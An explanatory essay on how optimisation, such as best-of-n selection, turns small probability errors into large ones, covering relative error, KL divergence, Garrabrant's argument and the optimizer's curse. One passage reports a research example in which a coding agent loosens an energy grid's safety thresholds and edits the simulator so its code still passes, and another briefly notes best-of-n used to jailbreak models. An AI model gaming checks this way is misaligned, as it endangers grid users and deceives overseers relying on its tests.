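# How optimisation amplifies errors in small probabilities, and how to assign probabilities to the outcomes of AI agents' actions

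## Models, outcomes and small probabilities

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or moving a robot's joints. To choose among actions, it needs an estimate of what each would lead to, which may be written down explicitly or be implicit in a neural network's weights. The standard method in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to list the possible results of each action, assign each result a probability and a value, and take the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. This method works if the probabilities are right, but they rarely are, and for rare events and untried actions they can be wrong by large factors.

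This raises two questions. What happens to errors in an agent's probabilities when the agent, or the process that trains it, uses them to pick the option that looks best? And how should we assign probabilities to the outcomes of an AI agent's actions when nobody has a full model of the agent or the world it acts in?

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to maintain its database, and the agent lists several plans. One plan archives old records slowly and saves the company 50 units of money. Another rebuilds the database in place and saves 100 units, but it might destroy the data, which would cost 10 million units. The choice between them depends on the probability that the rebuild destroys the data, which is likely too small for anyone to have measured directly.

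### The outcome distribution

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a mathematical study of agents that pursue flawed goals, supply convenient notation. An outcome, written o, is one possible result, in as much detail as the problem needs. For the coding agent in their own example, an outcome is the whole future sequence of prompts, incoming data and logs from testing and use. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; a fixed maintenance plan is a very simple policy. An environment, written ρ, turns a policy into probabilities of outcomes, so that ρ(o | π) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows policy π. These probabilities, taken over all outcomes, make up the outcome distribution. (It folds together what the agent does and how the world responds, which can go wrong separately.)

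If u(o) is the value of outcome o, the expected utility of a policy is the average value weighted by probability:

U(π) = Σₒ ρ(o | π) u(o)

An agent that follows the recipe picks the π with the largest U(π).

The formula has two factors, and either can be wrong. Marklund and colleagues study errors in u. Their agent plans with the true environment, ρ*, and maximises a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what its designers want. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software of an energy grid and is scored on outages and simulation tests passed. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. It predicts the consequences correctly, but the score rewards the wrong ones. Alternatively, u can be correct while the agent computes U(π) from a model, ρ̂, that differs from ρ*. A bad plan can rank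 first because its score is too high or because its estimated risk is too low, and real systems presumably have both errors at once.

The data are a third object between ρ* and ρ̂. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) criticises expositions of language models for often using one letter for three distributions: the unknown one that generates text, the observed one in the training corpus, and the one that the trained network computes. Training brings the network's distribution close to that of the corpus, but not necessarily to the unknown one, which the network generally cannot represent exactly. In the database example, the true rate at which rebuilds destroy data, the log of past rebuilds, and what the agent infers from the log are likewise three different things.

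Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss the same gap in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. They describe it in terms of realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's initial hypotheses and has nonzero probability. Much of learning theory relies on this assumption. But an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment and cannot hold an exact model of it, let alone of every alternative. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, an agent's probabilities may not match real frequencies, and its estimates of averages, such as expected utility, can be arbitrarily bad.

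### Absolute and relative error

Suppose the rebuild destroys data once in a million runs, but the agent's model gives a probability of one in ten thousand. The absolute error, or the difference between the two probabilities, is about 0.0001. The relative error, or the factor by which the estimate differs from the true probability, is 100.

If the accident caused a loss of 100 units, this mistake would change the expected utility by about a hundredth of a unit, which is too little to matter. With a loss of 10 million units, the true expected loss is 10 units and the estimated one is 1,000. The rebuild's true expected utility is 100 − 10 = 90 units, better than the archive plan's 50, but the model's estimate is 100 − 1,000 = −900. The agent therefore rejects the rebuild, and the company forgoes 40 units of expected utility.

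If the two numbers are swapped, so that the true probability is one in ten thousand and the estimate is one in a million, the absolute error and the factor stay the same. But the agent now computes a value of 90 for the rebuild and runs it. The rebuild's true expected value is −900, which leaves the company 950 units worse off in expectation than the archive plan would have. The break-even probability is five in a million. An estimate that is off by a factor of two does no harm if it is on the same side of that threshold as the true probability, but an estimate on the other side can lead to a large loss.

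The effect of a probability error on expected utility depends only on the absolute error multiplied by the stake. Moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.5001 on a 10-million-unit loss also shifts the total by 1,000 units. But the expected loss was already 5 million, so no sensible choice depends on the difference. With a rare disaster, the error can be a hundred times the true expected loss, and relative error measures this.

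The ratio also matters because small probabilities do not always stay small. A company that runs the rebuild a million times should expect one loss at the lower rate and a hundred at the higher one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from the worry that inputs which are very rare in training can become much more common in use, especially when an attacker chooses them. Picking the best of many options can also make a rare event common, even without an attacker, as Garrabrant (2018) points out in *Optimization Amplifies*. Multiplying the true probability and the estimate by the same factor multiplies the absolute error by that factor too, but does not change their ratio.

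The usual ways of scoring an estimate mostly miss this. Wu and Hilton note that squared error barely registers a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ estimated as 10⁻¹⁰. They use a loss inspired by the Itakura–Saito divergence, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. It is zero when the two agree, and it depends only on their ratio. Here is how several measures treat the two mistakes about the rebuild:

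| Measure | Truth 1 in 1,000,000, estimate 1 in 10,000 | Truth 1 in 10,000, estimate 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.000099 | 0.000099 |
| Squared error | 0.0000000098 | 0.0000000098 |
| Squared error of the logarithms | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 3.6 | 94.4 |

The last row penalises the underestimate about 26 times as heavily as the overestimate. Whether that is the right proportion depends on how much harm each mistake does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes the proportion adjustable, because an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate raises false alarms and wastes auditors' effort. Setting its parameter α to 0 gives squared error, and setting it to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At 1.5, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor count about equally. The paper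 also adds a small constant that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is exactly zero, where the Itakura–Saito loss is undefined. For the database, where an overestimate loses 40 units and an underestimate loses 950, a measure that penalises underestimates much more heavily seems right.

Plain counting usually gives an estimate of exactly zero for a rare event. Suppose the company tries the rebuild ten thousand times on copies of its database. The chance of seeing no loss is 99% if the true rate is one in a million, and still 37% if it is one in ten thousand. A clean record therefore favours the safer hypothesis by less than three to one, although the two rates differ by a factor of 100. Wu and Hilton make the general point that when a probability is well below one over the number of samples, the count is almost always zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

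### Two senses of "low-probability region"

The phrase "low-probability region" can mean either the events to which a model assigns little probability or the situations and actions that seldom or never occur in the data used to build the model. These can easily differ, although people conflate them. For example, a model may assign a high probability to one outcome of an action that never occurs in its data.

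Suppose the company has logged ten million restorations from backup, twelve of which failed. Failure is very unlikely, but the estimate of its probability is decent, probably within about a third of the truth. Now suppose the agent is considering a storage engine released last week. The log has no entries for it, but a model may well put the chance of a smooth migration at 99% by analogy with older engines. That probability is high, but almost no evidence supports it. The worst case is a tiny probability of disaster assigned to an action that nobody has tried.

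The observed frequency of any outcome of an untried action is zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related, purely theoretical problem in which an agent tries to compute what would follow from an action it is certain it will not take, and the formula for conditional probability divides by zero. A trained network will still return a number for an untried action, but it gets that number by extrapolating, and no observation of the action has corrected it.

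An experiment on language models separates the two senses. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, wanted to compare a model's probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, so the researchers trained a network of the GPT-2 family on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the probability of every sentence exactly. They then trained new networks on a million sentences sampled from this language. They measured error as the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the true one, which is relative error on a log scale.

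A medium-sized network's error on its training sentences fell to nearly zero by about the fifth pass through the data, at about the same time for common and rare sentences. On a separate test set, the network kept underestimating probabilities, more severely for rarer sentences. Some of the missing probability seems to have gone to garbled sentences, whose probability the models tended to overestimate. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. Rarity therefore increased the error mainly for sentences the training data did not cover. These networks were small by current standards and the data were text, so the sizes of the errors should not carry over to today's agents. I would expect the difference between cases the training data cover and cases they don't to carry over, though that is an inference.

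### Comparing whole distributions

Relative error describes one event at a time. The most common way to compare two entire distributions, P and Q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q. For each event, it takes the logarithm of the probability under P divided by the probability under Q, then averages these logarithms with weights from P. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

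The order of the arguments matters a great deal. Suppose a plan really loses data half the time, while a model puts the chance at 1%. Let P be the truth and Q the model. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats

KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

The badly misjudged event, data loss, has a weight of one half in the first line and one hundredth in the second. The difference between the two divergences can be arbitrarily large. If the true chance of data loss is 1% and the model rules it out completely, KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite and KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.01. A single event can dominate even when there are many possible outcomes. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) gives an example with ten outcomes, one of which has probability 0.000001 under p and 0.25 under q. The divergence is 0.351 nats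 from p to q and 2.934 from q to p, and that outcome accounts for essentially all of the larger figure.

When someone adjusts Q to match a fixed P, KL(P ‖ Q) is called forward KL and KL(Q ‖ P) is called reverse KL, a convention that *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) also follows. Aboulalaâ shows that ordinary language model training minimises forward KL, with the corpus as P and the model as Q. This penalises the model heavily for giving almost no probability to something in the corpus, but only mildly for spreading a little probability over things that never occur there, so models trained this way tend to put too much probability in the tail. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model that puts 3% of its probability on implausible next tokens (the word fragments from which it builds text). Over 500 tokens, it is practically certain to produce at least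 one implausible token.

KL divergence can also be small when the relative error in a probability is large. In the rebuild example, the true distribution P gives data loss a chance of one in a million, and the estimate Q gives it one in ten thousand. KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.00009 nats and KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.0004. The two distributions are nearly the same by either measure, but the expected loss is 10 units under P and 1,000 under Q.

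## How choosing the best of many options makes rare events common

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues in *Optimization Amplifies* that searching through many options and keeping an extreme one turns very small probabilities into large ones. A company that picks one maintenance plan at random and runs it once will probably never notice whether the risk of data loss was one in a million or one in ten thousand. The difference can matter when an agent chooses the plan, because agents do not pick plans at random.

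Garrabrant argues that people need to understand an AI system with something close to a mathematician's precision before they rely on it. A scientist, he says, is good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and a mathematician is good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The scientist's precision is enough for most purposes, and Garrabrant would settle for it if the danger were an asteroid, a plague or global warming. He thinks AI is different because optimisation makes events that are rare among the options more likely and turns slight differences in the target into large differences in the result. If so, an almost correct description of a system can give a completely wrong prediction of what it will do, and even someone who only wants to be approximately right needs the greater precision. Garrabrant offered this as a reason why MIRI and CHAI, two AI safety research groups, spent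 time on pure mathematics and proofs.

In a note at the end, he claims that any optimisation drastically distorts small probabilities and errors. This includes optimisation that isn't adversarial, where nobody is looking for failures on purpose.

### The largest of many draws

Garrabrant's first example uses random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He puts the chance that one such number exceeds 4 at about 0.006%, but that is the chance of landing more than 4 away from zero in either direction. The chance of exceeding 4 is half that, about 0.0032%, or one in 32,000.

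Suppose we draw n numbers and keep the largest. If each number exceeds 4 with probability p, all n stay at or below 4 with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the largest exceeds 4 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 3% for 1,000 draws and passes one half at about 22,000. With a million draws, the chance that none exceeds 4 is about 2 in 100 trillion. Each number still exceeds 4 with probability p, so the increase comes entirely from keeping the largest.

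This procedure, called best-of-n selection, draws n options from a base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of optimising a proxy, describes it as perhaps the simplest way to optimise. It is also practical. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high-scoring behaviour.

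The example supports a narrower claim than the one in Garrabrant's note. Optimisation makes a rare event common only if the event tends to go with a high score. Numbers above 4 become common in the example because the selection picks the largest number. If one number in 100,000 carried a red tag regardless of its size, the largest of a million numbers would carry a tag with probability one in 100,000, the same as a number picked at random. If only negative numbers carried tags, the largest would almost never carry one.

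Garrabrant is right, though, that this needs no adversary. A maintenance plan that skips the backup finishes sooner, so a search for the fastest plan will favour plans without backups, although nobody wants to lose data. An adversary merely chooses a score that is linked as strongly as possible to the bad outcome. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) mention in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that some researchers use best-of-n selection this way to jailbreak language models, which means getting them to break their safety rules.

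### A slight change in the target

The second example, which concerns the target itself, is to draw n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. The upper end of the interval is only slightly further away than the lower end (0.501 compared with 0.499), so the number kept should lie near 1.

A number above 0.998 is further from 0.499 than any number at the lower end can be. If at least one draw falls in that strip, the winner is near 1. If none does, the two ends are equally likely to supply the winner. The strip has width 0.002, so the winner comes from the upper end with probability

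1 − ½ × 0.998ⁿ

This is 51% of cases for 10 draws, 93% for 1,000, and all but about one in a billion for 10,000. If the target moves to 0.501, the result reverses, and the winner of 10,000 draws almost certainly lies near 0.

With 10 draws, the two targets give 51% and 49%, and an experimenter would need thousands of trials to notice the difference. With 10,000 draws, they give opposite results. If a target is δ from the midpoint, the strip is 2δ wide, so the offset begins to matter at around 1/(2δ) draws, which is about 500 here. An offset a thousand times smaller would begin to matter only with about a thousand times as many draws. Tests under weak optimisation can therefore be a poor guide to how the same system behaves under strong optimisation.

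However, the effect depends on a near tie between two very different options. If the target were 0.4, the winner would come from the upper end 95% of the time with only 10 draws, and moving the target by 0.002 would change almost nothing. Garrabrant does not argue that such near ties are common in real systems, and the example does not show whether they are.

### The n-fold limit

Best-of-n selection can make a property at most n times as likely. The chosen option can have the property only if at least one of the n draws has it. If a random option has the property with probability p, the probability that at least one draw has it is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, which is np.

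This argument holds for any score, even one that is mistaken, full of ties or designed by an attacker. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves the same limit for each individual output of a language model.

The limit also applies to outcomes, as long as the environment responds to a chosen plan as it would to the same plan drawn at random. Suppose the coding agent's drafts, taken at random, destroy the database once in a million runs. The best of 100 drafts then destroys it at most once in ten thousand runs. In the earlier example, a rebuild with that risk was 950 units worse than the slow archive plan. How close selection comes to the limit depends on how closely high scores are associated with data loss. Quantilisers, described in a later section, get their safety guarantee from a similar limit.

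The effect can be calculated more exactly if no two options tie. Let F be the fraction of the base distribution that scores below a given option. The option is chosen if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F^(n−1), and it could be any of the n draws. Selection therefore multiplies the option's probability density by nF^(n−1), a formula that *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also derives. With n = 10, options at the very top become ten times as common, the median option becomes about fifty times rarer, and options near the 77th percentile stay about as common as before.

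Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the options that selection chooses gives the KL divergence of best-of-n selection from the base distribution:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln F)

For a random option, F is uniform between 0 and 1, and −ln F follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Selection keeps the highest F, hence the smallest of n such exponential values, and the smallest has mean 1/n. The average of ln F is therefore −1/n, and

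KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000,000, ln n is 13.82 and the second term is almost exactly 1, so the divergence is 12.82 nats. The logarithm can be at most ln n, which corresponds to the n-fold limit, and its average is only about one nat below that maximum.

| Draws (n) | Chance that the largest normal draw exceeds 4 | n-fold limit on that chance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032% | 0.032% | 1.40 |
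| 1,000 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 32% | 8.21 |
| 22,000 | 50% | 70% | 9.00 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 100% | 12.82 |

The divergence grows slowly with the number of draws. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws, and by the same formula 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion. OpenAI therefore considers best-of-n selection suitable only for small amounts of optimisation and uses reinforcement learning to go further. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so the number of draws doesn't limit how much more likely it can make a rare event.

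The KL formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. Many papers have treated it as exact in all cases, but Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher. As n grows, selection almost always returns the better output, and the true divergence approaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 12.82 nats for a million draws and keeps rising. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain duplicates. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that it is exact if each output has its own score and the scores vary continuously. Long answers from a language model are probably close to this condition, while yes-or-no answers are far from it.

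### The puzzle of 82,000

Garrabrant opens his post with a puzzle about evidence and proof, which is to find the smallest number above 1 that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in every base from 2 up to n. For n = 2, 3 and 4 the answers are 2, 3 and 4. For n = 5 the answer is 82,000, which is 10100000001010000 in base 2, 11011111001 in base 3, 110001100 in base 4 and 10111000 in base 5. In base 6 it is 1431344, so it doesn't work for n = 6. Nobody has found a number that does, or proved that none exists. *A258107*, the sequence's entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, calls it a plausible conjecture that 82,000 is the last term.

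Garrabrant's scientist considers the matter settled. Fewer than 2ᵏ numbers have k digits in base 6 and use only 0s and 1s. Each of these numbers has at least k digits in base 5, and if those digits behave like random ones, each digit is a 0 or a 1 with probability 2/5. The expected number of solutions with k digits is then below 2ᵏ × (2/5)ᵏ = 0.8ᵏ, even without considering bases 3 and 4. This bound is about 2 in ten billion for k = 100, and it shrinks further as k grows.

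Search results are consistent with this. Mondot (2008), in *A146025*, lists the numbers that work in bases 2 to 5 as 0, 1 and 82,000, and a later comment on the entry reports a search up to 11 million decimal digits. Any number that works in bases 2 to 6 must also be on that list.

Much less has been proved. Burrell and Yu (2019), in *Digit expansions of numbers in different bases*, made what they believe is the first progress on the conjecture for bases 3, 4 and 5. They proved that the count of numbers up to N with only 0s and 1s in bases 4 and 5 grows more slowly than any power of N, which still allows infinitely many. The weak point in the scientist's argument is the assumption that a number's digits in one base are independent of its digits in another. Bloom and Croot (2025), in *Integers with small digits in multiple bases*, note that this clearly fails when one base is a power of another.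 Using the same heuristic, they conjecture that infinitely many numbers have only small digits (those below half the base) in bases 3, 5 and 7 at once. For three bases, they can prove only that infinitely many numbers have almost all their digits small, and by a rough calculation their theorem requires bases of at least 10⁹⁴.

Garrabrant concludes that the scientist and the mathematician are both right. The problem is unsolved, but anyone forced to choose between a 1% chance of destroying the world and destroying it only if such a number exists should choose the second.

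### How much precision does optimisation call for?

A reviewer of *Optimization Amplifies* objected that the puzzle supports the opposite of Garrabrant's conclusion. Building a superintelligence will not change whether the number exists, and to the reviewer, betting humanity on its nonexistence looks attractive. The reviewer added that AI safety may involve similar bets, where strong evidence is good enough without a proof.

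The objection is a little unfair to the post, since Garrabrant uses the puzzle as a contrast. He grants that evidence suffices there and then argues that AI is different. But the objection does identify a gap, because the puzzle also involves a search through an enormous number of options. The scientist's argument still holds because multiplying the number of candidates by the chance that each one works gives a tiny number. In the example with normal draws, by contrast, a million options times one in 32,000 gives about 32 expected cases, so the rare event is almost certain to be among the options.

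For numbers with only 0s and 1s in both base 3 and base 4, the same heuristic gives an expected count that grows by about 20% with each extra base-4 digit. A 100-digit number with only 0s and 1s in base 4 has a chance of less than one in a billion trillion of also having only 0s and 1s in base 3, yet there should be tens of millions that do. Burrell and Yu counted such numbers by computer, and there do appear to be infinitely many. Someone testing random 100-digit candidates would almost certainly never find one, but an optimiser looking for one could. Evidence of safety therefore needs to cover the whole set of options the optimiser can reach, and a low failure rate among random options does not.

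Another criticism came from a commenter who compared the argument with computer security. He wrote that security engineers care about the difference between 99.99% and 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, but not about the difference between 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and certainty. He argued that in practice nobody can prove the security of anything useful except the one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message, and that the security of everything else depends on physics and economics. He added that proofs are fragile, because an almost correct proof is worth little.

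Garrabrant partly answers this in his notes. He calls certainty that an AI system will be safe an impossibly high standard, and asks instead for a deep formal understanding like the one engineers have of steam engines and rockets. Another commenter added that people who tried to build a space rocket without calculus or orbital mechanics might get something into orbit after enough explosions, but could not expect it to work the first time. The critic replied that rocket engineers know which effects they can ignore, such as gravitational waves, whereas mathematicians cannot ignore the strange cases.

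The critic's argument seems stronger. If a rocket engineer's understanding is enough, then the difference between 99.99% and 100% is not what matters. The n-fold limit also suggests a standard between the scientist's and the mathematician's. Choosing the best of a million options can raise a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁶ per option to at most one in ten billion. A stronger search requires more precision, but only an unlimited search would require proof. However, relying on this limit requires knowing the failure rate among random options that accurately, and counting failures in a sample cannot establish a rate of 10⁻¹⁶. Some theoretical understanding of why failures are rare is probably necessary, which is close to what Garrabrant asks for. He also says that scientists and their experiments remain necessary.

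Another objection is that people constantly optimise against one another, and keep each other in check fairly well without deeply understanding how humans work. One commenter suggested that this balance might continue, step by step, as AI systems become more powerful. The reply was that securing software against people already takes the same kind of care as securing it against a superintelligence, and that failures do less damage when the attackers are human. The commenter accepted this for a superintelligence that maximises a single utility function, but doubted that the systems people deploy will work that way.

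Garrabrant's note about adversaries applies here too. Mutual checks work when an agent is trying to do harm and others can catch it. The search for the fastest maintenance plan involves no such agent. Adding more human or software reviewers will not help if they also prefer fast plans and do not look for missing backups.

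## Why the chosen option is usually misjudged

An agent comparing maintenance plans has only estimates of their value, whereas Garrabrant's optimiser has the exact size of every number it draws. An estimate can be high because the plan is good or because the estimate is wrong. Picking the highest estimate favours both good plans and overestimated ones, so the chosen plan tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

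Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They suggested that the resulting disappointments may be one reason managers distrust such analyses.

### Three options worth nothing

The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options each have a true value of 0. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who chooses the option with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

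The result does not require the errors to be normal or independent. Let j be the option that is truly best. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so it is estimated at least as high as j. On average, j's estimate equals its true value, and no option is worth more than j. The average estimate of the chosen option is therefore at least as high as its average true value. The two are equal only if the errors never change which option is chosen.

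For equally good options with normal errors, the average overestimate is:

| Number of options | Error with standard deviation 1 | Error with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 32.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 48.6 |

The overestimate is proportional to the noise but grows slowly with the number of options. Going from three options to a thousand does about as much as quadrupling the noise. (Heavy-tailed errors, which the next section covers, can make it grow much faster.)

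The overestimate also shrinks when the options really differ, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced their original figures, which were affected by a simulation error. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average (the original paper reported 0.22). When they are three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07.

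*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote a 2007 paper on the same bias, stresses that an optimiser may be choosing as well as the information allows even when it overestimates the option it picks. In the example with three worthless options, no other choice would have been better. The overestimate causes harm when someone relies on it, for example to decide whether the project is worth doing at all.

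However, if some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest one can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the analyst knows it. Ten others are worth 0, but the analyst's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. In 82% of cases, at least one of the ten is estimated to be worth more than 1, so the analyst chooses an option worth 0 over the one worth 1.

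Averaging over many decisions doesn't cancel the bias either. The 2007 paper considered an analyst who picks the option with the higher estimate from a pair in each of many situations, then averages the estimates of the chosen options to value the whole plan. If all the options are worth 0 and the errors have standard deviation 1, the average over a thousand situations will be close to 0.56, and adding more situations will tend to bring it closer to 0.56, not to 0.

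### The safest of a thousand actions

When an agent compares risks, it looks for the lowest estimate, so its estimate for the action it chooses tends to be too low rather than too high. Suppose the database agent can choose among a thousand maintenance actions, each of which destroys data once in 1,000 uses on average. The company tests each action 1,000 times on copies of the database. An action passes all its tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 368 actions have a perfect record. Roughly as many fail once, and the others fail more often. The average failure rate across all the tests is about one in 1,000, which is correct, but an agent that wants the safest action picks one of the 368 and estimates its risk as zero.

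If the action saves 100 units and losing the data does 10 million units of harm, the agent values the action at 100. Its true value, after subtracting the expected harm of 10,000, is 100 − 10,000 = −9,900.

More testing helps, but it takes a lot. With 10,000 tests per action, the best record would most likely show two failures where ten are expected, a fifth of the true rate. With 100,000 tests per action, it would show about 70 where 100 are expected. For actions that fail once in a million uses, the same accuracy would take 100 million tests per action.

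Choosing the action with the best test record is still worthwhile if some actions are safer than others. Suppose half of them fail once in 1,000 uses and half once in 10,000. An action with no failures in 1,000 tests then has a 71% probability of belonging to the safer half. Its expected failure rate is about 0.36 in 1,000, compared with 0.55 in 1,000 for an action picked at random.

### Why average loss hides large errors

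The company in that example tests every action equally often. Most models instead learn from logs, and their worst errors are likely to be in the situations and actions that the logs rarely cover. Correcting these errors does little to reduce the training loss, which is usually an average over the data.

Suppose a model's value estimates are exact except in a region that holds one millionth of the data, where they are 1,000 too high. This adds 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 to the average absolute error, too little to notice. But an optimiser that picks the highest estimate will choose from that region, so the average error of its choices will be 1,000.

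Squared error gives large mistakes more weight, so the same region would add 1 to the average loss. That helps only if the data include cases from the region. A test set of 10,000 cases will almost certainly contain none, in which case the loss is zero by either measure.

The direction of the error also matters. If the model's estimates were 1,000 too low in that region, the average loss would be the same, but the optimiser would not choose options there. So errors that cancel out over the data may not cancel out over the options the optimiser chooses.

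The optimiser's average error depends on how many options it searches. If it draws n options from the same distribution as the data and keeps the one that looks best, the n-fold limit from the last section caps its average error at 0.001n, which is 0.1 for 100 draws. With a million draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one falls in the region. If the optimiser picks such an option whenever it draws one, its average error across all searches is about 630.

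### A model that passes the usual checks

Researchers often use a model to find a better way of making decisions and then use a model again to estimate the improvement. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers of this kind in the journal *Management Science*. (The winner's curse is an older name for a similar effect in auctions, where the winning bidder has often misjudged the value.) In 53 of the papers, the claimed improvement relied on a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

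Many of the papers offered no defence of this. Those that did mostly cited the model's accuracy, its stability when retrained, or its calibration, meaning that predicted rates match observed ones. A few used sample splitting, which trains the model that chooses on one part of the data and the model that evaluates on another. Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples to show that these defences can all hold even when the predicted gain is false.

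In one example, an action is a number t between 0 and 1. Its value rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 100 at t = 0.99, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over the range fits a straight line through the origin. The best fit has a slope of 99.5 and a root-mean-square error of about 6. The optimiser picks t = 1 because the fitted line is highest there. The model predicts a value of 99.5 for that action, but the true value is 0.

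Sample splitting makes no difference, because with unlimited data, every split gives the same line. Moving the peak closer to 1 can make the model arbitrarily accurate, but it slightly increases the disappointment.

The paper's claim that such an accurate model is automatically well calibrated is weaker, because it holds only on average. In the top 1% of the range, the line predicts about 99, while the true values average 50. An analyst who checked only the highest predictions would find this error, but with many variables instead of one, there may be too few cases near the optimiser's choice for such a check.

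A straight line cannot represent the true curve in this example, but the model in the paper's other example can represent the truth. An agency sends refugees to town A or town B. A refugee's outcome is bx plus noise, where b is a positive constant and x is a personal characteristic, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The town makes no difference to the outcome, but the agency has sent almost everyone to B.

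The model allows x to have one effect in both towns and a further effect only in B. Nearly all the data come from B, so they determine the sum of the two effects, b, but not the size of each. Analysts commonly stabilise such a model with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and here splits b about evenly between the two effects. The predictions for B are then right, at bx/2 + bx/2 = bx. For A, the model predicts bx/2, which is too high if x is negative. The optimiser therefore sends refugees with negative x to A, for a predicted average gain of about 0.2b, when the true gain is zero. A model trained on separate data divides b the same way and predicts the same gain.

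Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that with a correct model family, the error disappears as the data grow without limit. They prevent this in their proof by shrinking town A's share of the data as the dataset grows. The example therefore applies to actions that stay rare in the data, which is a common situation.

They also ran a simulation with 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees, designed so that no reassignment within the locations' capacities could raise the expected employment rate. The procedure from an influential 2018 study of refugee placement still predicted a gain of about 60%. Published studies of real placements had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

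Several researchers from the 2018 study later checked its results without relying only on the model (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*). They used inverse probability weighting, which averages the outcomes of refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, giving more weight to those for whom that was less likely. In the original data, 33.7% of refugees found work, and the model predicted that the algorithm would raise this by 13.2 percentage points. The estimated gain was 14.2 points with weighting, and 9.6 with a method that combines weighting with the model's predictions.

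These figures give no sign that the model was too optimistic, but their 95% confidence intervals (−0.4 to 28.8 points and −4.5 to 23.6 points) are too wide to rule out a large overestimate. Bastani and colleagues' simulation shows that the model could have predicted gains of this size even if there were none, though they do not claim that the real gains are false.

### Correcting estimates with a prior

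Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The adjustment starts from a prior, a probability distribution for an option's value before anyone has estimated it. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate has normal error with variance σ², the adjusted estimate is

m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (estimate − m)

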